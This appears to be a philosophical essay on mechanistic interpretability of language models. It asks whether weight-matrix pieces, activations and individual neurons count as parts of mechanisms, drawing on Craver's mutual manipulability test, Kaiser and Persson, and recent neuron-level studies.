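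This account implies that forces still exist when they cancel, and Massin's best evidence is that they still have effects. Suppose two horses on opposite banks tow a barge along a canal. If one pulls with a force of (4, 3) and the other with a force of (4, −3), the total is (8, 0), which points straight along the canal. The sideways pulls cancel, but they put the barge under tension, and an owner afraid it would split would have to reinforce it from side to side. Each horse's pull can be divided into components in infinitely many ways. Massin prefers components along and across the barge's acceleration because the tension lies across it.

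The identity matrix has a 0 for the connection from the first input to the second output, and the opposing contributions of 1.5 and −1.5 never appear when the computer runs the network on (3, 0). By contrast, if one neuron adds 5 to the stream along some direction and another subtracts 5, the computer has calculated an activation for each neuron, so each contribution corresponds to a value it computed.

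Dethier, in *Forces in a true and physical sense*, offers a more general test. Many sets of forces have the same sum and predict the same motion, but only those that represent particular physical interactions, such as a collision or a gravitational attraction, are real. By this test, the earth's pull on the apple and the air's resistance are both real forces. The components of gravity on a sledge, along the slope and into it, are not, because the earth's attraction is a single interaction.

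By this standard, the contributions of two neurons look real because each has its own source. The diagonal pieces of the identity matrix look more like the two parts of gravity on the sledge. To argue that these pieces are real, one would have to find something in the network that separates them, as different interactions separate the forces on the apple.

### A boat that goes nowhere

Cancellation also causes trouble for the idea of an activity. The main example in Persson's *Mechanism-as-activity and the threat of polygenic effects* is a motorboat whose engine drives it east. When a wind from the east exactly balances the engine, the boat stays where it is. Persson argues that an entity engages in an activity only if it is really doing it, so a wheel engages in spinning only if it is spinning. Since the boat isn't moving, nothing is driving it forward or back. But the engine and the wind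 both cause it to stay put, so there seem to be two causes and no activity.

If the wind blows from the south instead, the boat ends up to the northeast. The two causes produce a single motion, which differs from both the eastward motion the engine would have produced alone and the northward motion the wind would have produced alone. Persson concludes that an account based on activities can't adequately account for several causes acting on the same property. The problem doesn't arise when the causes act on different properties, as when warmth ripens an apple and ultraviolet light reddens it.

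Both situations arise all the time in a transformer, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Two neurons that write at right angles are like the warmth and the light, since each changes a different property of the stream, while two that write in opposite directions are like the engine and the wind. The same is true of attention heads and transcoder features, so Persson's objection is not specific to weights.

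One answer is to describe the activity by what each contributor does rather than by the overall result. If one person pays £5 into an account and another withdraws £5 the same day, both transactions take place although the balance ends the day unchanged. Persson considers a similar reply about the boat, that its propeller is turning, and objects that the turning happens at a lower level than the boat's motion. The objection is less convincing for neurons, because a neuron's reading, thresholding and writing are the steps that an explanation of the network describes.

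The answer works less well for the pieces of a single weight matrix. The two diagonal pieces don't act separately on the input (3, 0), because the network never calculates their individual contributions. Those contributions are calculated only when researchers run the decomposition with its pieces kept apart.

Bushnaq and colleagues count two cancelling pieces as causally important if removing either one alone would change the output. This test doesn't rely on activities, and it gives the right answer for the boat, because the wind would push it west if the engine were switched off.

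### Taking one piece away

Removing a piece is also the best reply to the claim that the pieces are only coordinates. Subtracting the piece that reads (1, 1) from the identity matrix leaves the weights ½, −½, −½ and ½. The edited matrix turns (3, 3) into (0, 0) and returns (3, −3) unchanged. The piece therefore corresponds to something the network can lose while keeping the rest.

This reply is incomplete, because anyone can subtract any matrix from another of the same size. Similarly, pushing a sledge uphill can cancel the downhill part of gravity, but that doesn't make the downhill part a separate force. The answer depends on how selective the effect is. Suppose every input the network receives lies on one of the two diagonals.

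| Piece removed | Output for (3, 3) | Output for (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | (3, −3) |
| The diagonal piece that reads (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |
| The axis piece that reads (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) |

Removing the diagonal piece affects only one kind of input, whereas removing the axis piece damages both kinds. The inputs the network receives therefore give the diagonal pieces the separation they seemed to lack. If the inputs lay on the axes instead, the axis pieces would have that separation.

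In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) shows why a causal role is not enough to make something a part without a further standard. An explanation of how a nerve cell passes on a signal could divide the cell into four quarters and say that each quarter changes the state of the next. This would be causally correct but explain almost nothing, because quarters are the wrong units. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error. Splitting a matrix along the axes when the network uses it along the diagonals is the same kind of error.

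Selective removal can distinguish a real property of the matrix from a mere way of writing the matrix down, but it doesn't prove that the removed piece is an entity. Bleach can remove a shirt's colour without changing its shape, yet the colour is a property of the shirt, not an entity.

Whether such a piece is also an entity depends on how strictly we use the word. If entities must be material objects, as Kaiser holds, then parameter components don't qualify, but neither do neurons or activation features, since none of them is a separate object in the computer. If having its own role in the computation is enough, then a piece with its own read direction, write direction and occasions of use counts as an entity as much as a neuron does. The property objection is correct for single weights, but it gives no reason to prefer activations to well-chosen pieces of the weights.

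The evidence for well-chosen pieces comes mostly from small models. In the most striking example, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a swap to make a 12-layer model confuse "np" with "pd". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a successor to VPD, reports that VPD's pieces become uninterpretable and work poorly for editing in models larger than the four-layer one.

### Rules

Someone could also argue that the weights are the rule by which activations change, and that a rule is not a part of what it governs. Stuart Glennan's definition of a mechanism seems to support this, since it separates parts from the generalisations that describe how they interact. The read weights appear only as constants in the generalisation that describes the example neuron, just as the gravitational constant appears in Newton's law of gravity but is not a part of the solar system.

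Constants in a generalisation can be of different kinds. By Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance, so a circuit with a 12-volt battery and a resistance of 6 ohms carries a current of 2 amperes. The 6 is a constant in the equation for this circuit, but it is also a property of a resistor, which is a part that someone could replace. The gravitational constant is different, because nobody can change it in just one region of the solar system. A weight is like the resistance, because an engineer can change it in one neuron without changing the others.

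Machamer and colleagues would go further. They think that generalisations describe activities, and that adding a law to explain why the activities are productive does "no philosophical work". If they are right, the weights must be something about the entities in the mechanism, not a rule outside it. This raises again the question of whether the weights are properties.

In another sense, a system contains a rule if something inside it is responsible for all the cases that fit the rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses this idea to ask whether language models have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. One of Davies's requirements is causal systematicity, roughly that when many steps from input to output follow one pattern, they should have a common causal explanation. A network that used the same few weights to close every bracket could meet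 this requirement, but a lookup table with a separate entry for each sentence could not, even if its outputs were identical.

Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that certain features of language models' architecture let them meet the requirements for it. If Budding is right, we can call the weights a rule and still treat pieces of them as parts, because a tacitly known rule has to be present in the system as a common cause.

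### Data for a processor

Another version of the objection is that weights are only data and the processor does everything, since it reads the weights from memory, multiplies, and stores the results. Goodfire calls the parameters "neural code" and the activations the model's "thoughts", which suggests that the weights are instructions rather than data. The difference between code and data is slight in a computer, since both are numbers that the processor reads.

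The processor reads the activations too, so the objection gives no reason to prefer one decomposition to the other.

Something can be part of a mechanism even if it is only read. A cell's machinery reads DNA without altering it, just as a processor reads weights. Biologists still include DNA in the mechanism of protein synthesis, because which protein the cell makes depends on the DNA sequence. Machamer and colleagues point out that if a single base were different, and the cell made proteins as usual, the resulting protein might bind more tightly.

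The hardware also complicates the claim that weights are fixed. On each pass, the computer copies the weights from its main memory to the circuits that multiply them, so the charges that represent a weight are created and replaced many times while the number stays the same. Premise 3 is therefore true of the network as a computation but not of the machine that runs it. A critic who says only the hardware is real can't also rely on premise 3.

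### Multipliers that change during a run

Some numbers in the computation multiply other values, as weights do, but change from one input to the next. The most familiar are the fractions by which an attention head multiplies the values from different positions in the text before adding them. Suppose two earlier positions have the values 4 and 10. If the fractions are 0.75 and 0.25, the result is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. On another text they may be 0.25 and 0.75, which gives 8.5. A neuron also multiplies and adds, using its read weights, but training has already set those weights, whereas the network computes the head's fractions from the text.

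A head might take everything from the previous token, whatever the text. The network would still compute the multipliers on each pass, but they would always be 1 for the previous token and 0 for the others. An engineer could replace the calculation with a fixed table of ones and zeros without changing any output. According to the argument from fixity, the multipliers could be a part before this replacement, because the network produces them during the run, but could not be one afterwards. This is hard to believe, since they do exactly the same thing to the same vectors in both cases.

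Some models use linear attention, which blurs the distinction further. In its simplest form, the model keeps a matrix S that starts at zero. For each token it computes two vectors, a key k and a value v, and adds a piece to the matrix:

S ← S + v kᵀ

To look something up, the model computes a query vector q and multiplies it by S. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 3), and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value (5, 1). After the first token, the rows of S are (2, 0) and (3, 0). After the second, they are (2, 5) and (3, 1). The query (1, 0) then returns (2, 3), the first token's value, and the query (0, 1) returns (5, 1).

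Each piece v kᵀ reads the direction k and writes along the direction v, so it has the same form as one of VPD's rank-one subcomponents, but the model computes it while processing the text. Researchers call such a matrix "fast weights" because it works like a weight matrix but changes within a run.

The same calculation can also be described without any fast weights, since

(v kᵀ) q = v (k · q)

The left side multiplies the query by a matrix, and the right side multiplies the value vector by the attention amount k · q. The two sides are always equal, so we can describe the same computation either as a changing weight matrix or as attention amounts acting on stored vectors. Whether something is a weight or an activation here depends on how we write the formula.

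Once the model has added the first token's piece to S, that piece stays there unchanged for the rest of the text, at least in this simple version. If the piece can be a part of the mechanism each time a later token looks something up, then something can be a part while it is fixed. A subcomponent of the trained weights does the same job and differs only in that it was in place before the text began.

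Other experimental models use small training steps to update even their ordinary weights as they process input, so premise 3 is false of them.

| Multiplier | What sets it | Does it change during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight | Training | No |
| Attention amount | The text | The network computes it anew at each position |
| Fast weight | The text | Yes, as the model reads each token |
| Weight updated while running | Training, then the text | Yes, with each training step |

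Switching off the updates in such a model would leave the next multiplication the same, so whether a matrix counts as a part should not depend on whether it changes. Synapses suggest that whether a part changes depends on which process we are explaining and how long that process takes. A synapse's strength may hardly change while a single signal crosses it, but it may change a great deal over an hour of learning. The synapse is part of both the mechanism that passes on the signal and the mechanism of learning.

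### Pieces that a run does not use

Even if fixed pieces can be parts, most of them seem to do nothing on any given input. In VPD's decomposition of the small language model, only about 2% of the pieces in use matter at an average position in a text. When the text contains no brackets, a piece that helps to close brackets might be an inactive part, or it might not be a part of that run at all.

Kaiser's account supports the second answer because it requires every part to do something during the run, and having an unused ability is not enough. But Kaiser also distinguishes the components of a mechanism from the parts of an object. A mechanism is responsible for one behaviour, while what counts as a part of an organism depends on everything the organism characteristically does. An airbag that never inflates is part of the car throughout a journey, but it isn't part of the mechanism that moved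 the car. Similarly, the bracket piece is part of the network and of its mechanism for closing brackets, but not of the mechanism for one output on a text without brackets.

A piece can "do nothing" in two senses, which Bushnaq and colleagues measure separately. Causal importance estimates whether the piece is needed to produce the output. Subcomponent activation measures how strongly the piece responds to its input, and equals the length of the write direction multiplied by the reading. For example, a piece with the read direction (1, 2) and a write direction of length 3 has an activation of 9 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the input (2, −1).

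A piece can have an activation of 9 and a causal importance of 0 if something later in the network suppresses its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expect superposition to make this common. Such a piece is active but not relevant, just as a beating heart makes a sound that plays no role in pumping blood.

A piece with an activation of 0 raises the opposite problem. On the input (2, −1), the computer still multiplies 1 by 2 and 2 by −1 and adds the results to get 0. If involvement in this arithmetic were enough, every weight in a matrix would be a part of every run that used the matrix. So activity can't be the only test, and we have to decide most cases by relevance to the output.

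Pieces can be more or less relevant. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could predict how soon researchers should drop each piece from the description as they accept a less accurate account of the output. A short description would include only the pieces with the largest effects, and a longer one would include more.

A realist about mechanisms can answer the worry that this makes the parts of a run depend on the researchers' patience. Kaiser points out that scientists can choose which phenomenon to explain without choosing which entities are relevant to it. In a network, the phenomenon could be that the model ranks a closing bracket as the most likely next token, or that it gives the bracket a probability of exactly 0.83. A piece that moves the probability from 0.82 to 0.83 could be relevant to the second phenomenon and irrelevant to the first.

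## The neuron as a part with fixed weights and a changing activation

A neuron easily counts as an entity, whereas it takes some argument to show that a piece of a weight matrix is one. Engineers build the neuron into the network, and it stays in place from one input to the next. Its read and write weights are its properties, its activity is what it does with each input, and its activation is the resulting state. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero.

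A neuron also remains the same neuron when training changes its weights, just as a nerve cell remains the same cell when its synapses strengthen. Cammarata describes one that at first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A subcomponent has no such built-in identity. To follow one through training, researchers would have to decompose the network again at each stage and decide which new subcomponent continues the old one.

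Being an entity doesn't make a neuron a useful part of an explanation. Every transistor in a laptop is an entity with activities, but nobody explains a spelling checker one transistor at a time. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) drew a similar distinction when they called the neuron the network's most natural computational unit but not "a natural unit for human understanding". Several works from 2026 challenge the second claim.

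### Gates and poles

The example neuron has a single read direction, (1, 2), but neurons in many current language models have two. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives a common formula:

activation = Swish(g) × u

Here g measures the input along one read direction, called the gate, and u measures it along the other. Swish(g) equals g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is close to g when g is large and positive and close to 0 when g is large and negative.

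Suppose the gate reads (1, 0) and the other read direction is (0, 1).

| Input | g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| (4, −3) | 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| (−4, 3) | −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| (−4, −3) | −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

The gate determines whether the neuron contributes much. When the gate is open, u determines the sign of the activation. A positive activation pushes the stream along the write direction and a negative one pushes it the opposite way, whereas a ReLU neuron with a fixed write direction can push it only one way.

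Researchers call the two signs of a neuron's activation its poles. They study the poles separately because the inputs that make a neuron strongly positive may have little in common with those that make it strongly negative, and because the two poles have opposite effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most activations in Gemma 3 4B are near zero and that the strong ones fall into two groups, one for each sign, both with the gate open. Within each group, the neuron responds to a single input direction.

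The two poles share all their weights, so it seems best to count them as one entity with two activities, like a piston that pushes on one stroke and pulls on the next.

We can also learn something about a neuron's activity from its weights, without running the network. *Understanding Gated Neurons* sorts neurons into six classes by the angles between their read and write directions. A depletion neuron, for example, removes from the stream the direction that its gate reads. The input determines whether a neuron makes the kind of change its weights specify, and how strongly.

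### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an earlier project with far worse results, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

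The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because having one job is a looser standard than having activations that a short explanation can predict. Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Cammarata also describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated jobs. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which the automatic tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

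Cammarata has also changed his mind about a well-known case. In 2019, he and Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". If he's right, the combination is like an autoencoder feature that no later neuron responds to. The connections from the car feature to the dog neurons would still exist, but the combination wouldn't be a part that carries information about cars.

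In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up Cammarata's essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

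They then traced which components drive each neuron and which later components use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to predict when each neuron would fire. This model distinguished passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles those passages. In a harder test, the model predicted strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons contribute when they fire strongly.

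Neurons can also explain some of what transcoder features explained in the Dallas experiment. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a similar question and found 257 neurons with high estimated contributions to the answer. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Altering any group except "state" changed the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, they could change the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron.

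These neurons belong to the original network, so the analysis doesn't depend on a substitute model that might misrepresent it. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, and the neat six-group diagram omits about nine tenths of the neurons that passed their threshold.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, traditionally John. On both prompts, it adds "John" to the stream. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only the prompts' topics, which have little in common. Shone and Dunlap, who found this example in research at Anthropic, note that an automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. They also found that the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative,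 so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its write direction.

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute to the model's output as well as by what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

This way of judging neurons fits the mechanists' idea that a part belongs to a mechanism because of what it does. A smoke alarm goes off for burning toast, a house fire and sometimes steam from a shower, but its only job is to sound a warning. Someone who knew only its triggers might think it had three jobs. Similarly, a list of the texts that make a neuron fire describes the circumstances of its activity but not the activity itself.

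However, looking only at what a neuron writes would be too lenient, because every neuron writes along a single line, whether or not it has one job. Suppose a neuron writes along (1, 1), one later neuron reads (1, 0) and detects cars, and another reads (0, 1) and detects dogs. The first neuron then increases the input to both whenever its activation is positive. To identify its activity, we have to know what the rest of the network does with its output.

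Shone and Dunlap looked for unrelated concepts in what a neuron contributes, which goes further than checking for a single write direction. But a count of cases doesn't show whether a neuron does different jobs on different occasions. The modes that Tigges and colleagues identified are more useful for this question, because they are based on both what drives the neuron and what uses its output.

Some researchers at Anthropic do not accept the favourable verdict. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context. They also warn against inferring a function directly from a strong connection. Anthropic researchers had found that many connections between transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because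 the connected features were never active together. A neuron may have similar connections, which would be among its properties but irrelevant to the behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which supports treating neurons as parts. Glennan requires parts to be robust enough to study elsewhere, and moving outputs between layers is a more serious test of this than copying a weight matrix into another program. Steering models with neurons' write directions also worked about as well as trained methods.

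### More neurons in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues had found in one model holds more widely. The study covered 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four families of dense models (models without experts), the share of neurons needed fell with size, while the number rose.

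| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is always on. When inneratom-ai included that expert and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

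These results make it harder to understand a large model neuron by neuron, but they don't show that neurons aren't parts. A living cell is still a mechanism although it contains thousands of kinds of protein. The number of parts also depends on the phenomenon being explained. Preserving almost all of a model's predictions involves far more than choosing between "is" and "are". For such choices, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb when the other neurons were held at their average activations.

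inneratom-ai also questions how much of the neurons' selectivity is their own. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with an ordinary clustering procedure made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Even if the result holds there, a neuron that has one job because of the tokens it receives still has one job. A valve in the heart also depends on the surrounding vessels for its role. But an explanation of the neuron's behaviour would then have to include the router.

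### Facts spread over many neurons

The interpretability researcher Heimersheim accepts that neurons may be cleaner than researchers had thought, but doubts that neurons alone can explain a language model. Models seem to look up more facts and perform more independent computations than they have neurons, and he sees no way they could do this if each neuron had only one meaning. He adds that the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly can suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation of it.

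Neurons with simple functions could store some facts in combination. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, so if each pair represented a fact, there would be more facts than neurons. But if three neurons are active at once, all three pairs they form are active too, and later layers may not be able to distinguish the relevant pair from the other two. The same kind of interference limits superposition.

Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A "John" neuron, for example, could contribute to many facts about people called John. If models recall facts this way, the mechanism for recalling one is a group of neurons, and each neuron can still be a part of it, just as the heart and lungs are both parts of the system that together delivers oxygen to the muscles.

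Linsefors thinks the residual stream needs superposition much more than the neurons do. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) cites as one piece of evidence that VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons implemented many more separate functions than there are neurons, we might expect VPD to find more subcomponents than neurons. But this is only indirect evidence, because VPD's count depends on its penalties and it may have missed some subcomponents.

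testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt and attempts to get round its safeguards. Such inputs could reveal modes that ordinary text doesn't. A neuron would not stop being a part if it had an unexpected mode, but researchers would have been wrong about which mechanisms it belongs to.

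### Attention has no neurons

Neurons account for only some of a transformer's computation. They are distinct units because the ReLU or gate acts on each one individually, but no such operation separates units in the part of an attention head that carries information. In that part, one matrix maps the vector at each position to a vector with fewer dimensions, and a second matrix maps a weighted sum of these smaller vectors back to the residual stream. Rotating all the smaller vectors and adjusting the second matrix to match would leave the head's output unchanged, so their coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

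Parameter components can span several attention heads, so a single head isn't always the right unit for explaining a behaviour, even though it is a natural unit of the architecture. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes heads in GPT-2 Small that attend broadly to the surrounding text and jointly influence neurons in the first layer. One of these neurons, which distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, is easy to identify as a unit, but the input it depends on comes from several heads together.

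Arora and colleagues build their circuits from neurons. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so their circuits still don't explain why the heads attend where they do.

### Groups of neurons

If an individual neuron is a part, we don't have to choose between its weights and its activation, because we need both to explain why it added "John" to the stream.

The choice returns when researchers have to group neurons. Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation and call for principled ways of clustering them. Suppose there are three neurons:

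| Neuron | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Texts about Texas | "Austin" |
| B | Texts about Texas | "cowboy" |
| C | Texts about live music | "Austin" |

Grouping neurons by their activations puts A with B, while grouping them by their write weights puts A with C. A mechanist can accept both groups, using the first to explain how the model responds to a text about Texas and the second to explain what can make it output "Austin".

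This answer is less helpful when a neuron belongs to several groups to different degrees. Suppose a network computes one quantity as 0.8 times A's activation plus 0.6 times B's, and another as 0.6 times A's minus 0.8 times B's. Listing the neurons in each group can't distinguish the two quantities, because both lists contain A and B. We can describe the difference by the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) in the space of activations, or by splitting the weights applied to A's and B's activations into one piece for each quantity. Neurons may be the parts that make up both computations, but we still have to decide whether the larger parts are directions of activation, pieces of the weights or both.

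## Testing for parts by changing activations and changing weights

When biologists want to know whether something belongs to a mechanism, they interfere with it. The philosopher Carl Craver turned this practice into a test of constitutive relevance, the relation that makes something a part of the mechanism for a phenomenon and not merely a bystander or a background condition. The test is called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, give three conditions that together are enough to make an entity X relevant:

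- X is part of the system.
- Some change to what X does changes the phenomenon (the bottom-up condition).
- Some change to the phenomenon changes what X does (the top-down condition).

Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The worm no longer backs away if a biologist removes a certain touch-sensitive neuron, and that neuron fires when the biologist taps the worm's head.

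Craver and Bechtel (2007) point out in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that a loss of function after a lesion is only provisional evidence that the missing thing was part of the mechanism, because it may have been a background condition. A computer's power supply is one such condition. Unplugging the computer stops a language model from answering "Austin", but asking about Oakland instead of Dallas doesn't change what the power supply does.

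### Weights and the top-down condition

The phenomenon here is the output of the example neuron. On the input (1, 1), setting the neuron's activation to 0 changes the output from 9 to 0, and switching to the input (1, −1) changes both the activation and the output, so the activation meets both conditions. A read weight meets only the bottom-up condition, because changing the weight can change the output but no input changes the weight. So far, this gives no more reason to count the weights as parts than to count the power supply as one.

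How much this matters depends on whether a part must pass the test. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, hold that anything that fails either condition is not a part. Craver and colleagues reject this reading. Craver offered success in both directions as sufficient evidence of relevance and failure in both as sufficient evidence of irrelevance, so the test is inconclusive if only one manipulation works. The passage that Baumgartner and Gebharter quote from Craver supports this weaker reading, since the word "sufficient" appears in both claims. The top-down failure therefore doesn't rule weights out as parts, but it doesn't support including them either.

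A better defence is that the top-down condition concerns what X does, not X itself. Tapping the worm's head makes the neuron fire, but it remains the same neuron. Starting a planetary gearbox changes how hard the outer ring pushes back, though the ring stays still. So for a piece of the weights, we need to know whether a new prompt changes how the network uses it.

VPD provides two possible measures of use, causal importance and subcomponent activation. Causal importance, which estimates whether the network needs a piece on a given input, has two problems as a measure of use. First, whether the network needs one piece can depend on the others. Suppose two pieces each contribute 5 to a total that a later step caps at 5. Removing either piece alone makes no difference, but removing both does. VPD's penalty on importance favours marking just one of them as needed, and it could be either, although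 both are doing the same thing. Second, causal importance estimates what would happen if someone removed the piece, so using it for the top-down condition would largely repeat the bottom-up experiment.

A subcomponent's activation, or how strongly it responds to its input, is a better measure of what it does. The activation can change with a new input, and removing the subcomponent can show whether its response matters to the output.

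A piece of the weights could be a part even though this number depends on the activations, which someone could argue are what really changes. Biologists count the worm's neuron as a part even though it fires only because of signals that reach it. This comparison assumes that a piece of the weights is an entity, as the neuron is, and no manipulation can establish that.

### Two revisions of the test

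Baumgartner and Gebharter also have a more basic objection to mutual manipulability. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in them drops and their tissue collapses. Nobody can change the folding without changing at least one of these events. But Craver's test relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an intervention on a cause may influence the effect only through that cause. Touching the plant can't meet this standard, because it acts on the folding and its parts together.

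Baumgartner and Gebharter call such an intervention fat-handed and base an additional criterion on this problem. If every way of changing the phenomenon also changes at least one of the proposed parts, the best explanation is that those parts make up the phenomenon. Since nobody can test every such change, the conclusion is always open to revision.

In the example neuron, neither the activation alone nor the weights alone meet this criterion. Any new input that changes the output also changes the activation, but raising the write weight from 3 to 4 changes the output from 9 to 12 while the activation stays at 3. A new input can also change the output without changing any of the weights. A list that contains both the activation and the write weight meets the criterion. Adding the output to a list of activations would also work, but only by counting the phenomenon as one of its own parts.

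A defender of activations could say that editing the weights is not a relevant intervention. That is reasonable if they only want to explain why two inputs give different outputs, but less reasonable if they want to explain how the neuron turns inputs into outputs.

Craver, Glennan and Povich revise the test differently, by treating a mechanism as a process with a start and an end. In the worm, the process starts with the tap on the head and ends with the reversal. In the top-down experiment, a biologist starts the process, checks that it ends as usual and records what the part does in between. This way, nobody has to intervene on a whole to affect its own part. There are also two bottom-up experiments, one that inhibits the part and one that stimulates it. For a model that answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas, the three experiments would be as follows.

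| Experiment | On a "Texas" feature | On a piece of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part and start the process | Suppress the feature while the model reads about Dallas | Remove the piece and give the model the same prompt |
| Stimulate the part | Add the feature while the model reads another prompt | Add activation along the piece's read direction |
| Start the process and record the part | Measure the feature's coefficient as the model answers | Measure the piece's activation as the model answers |

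Strengthening an idle piece of the weights does not stimulate it. A piece that reads the direction (1, 2) contributes nothing on the input (2, −1), because the dot product is zero, and it would still contribute nothing if its weights were ten times larger. To make it contribute, an engineer has to change either the activations it reads or its read direction, and changing the read direction makes it a different piece. A full set of experiments on a piece of the weights therefore includes an experiment on activations.

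Craver and colleagues argue that the combined results show a part and its activity lie causally between the start of the process and its end. In a network, the activity of a piece of the weights in response to a prompt lies between the prompt and the answer. A weight considered only as a number does not, because the prompt doesn't cause it.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this theory turns constitution into a kind of causation and offers no way to show that something isn't a part. For example, cutting the power prevents the answer, but no increase in voltage makes a model say "Austin", so the power supply fails the stimulation experiment. Since Craver and colleagues offer the experiments only as sufficient evidence, this failure doesn't show that the power supply isn't a part. The revised test can therefore support including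 some pieces of the weights, but it can't justify excluding anything.

### Changing one run and changing every run

Millière and Buckner compare interventions on neural networks to biologists' methods, such as stimulating a region of the brain or knocking out a gene. In activation patching, which resembles brain stimulation, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and sees how the output changes. Weight ablation is more like knocking out a gene, because the removed weights are missing for every input.

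Causal tracing is a well-known form of patching. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activation at one token and layer, and measures how much of the probability returns:

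tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and the restored activation) − p(Seattle, with noise)

Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. A large effect shows that the restored activations carry information the rest of the network can use to produce "Seattle".

The table compares the two kinds of experiment on the example neuron. In one, a researcher sets the activation to 0 during a single run on the input (1, 1). In the other, the researcher permanently removes the read weight of 2.

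| Input | Original output | Output after changing the activation in one run | Output after removing the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

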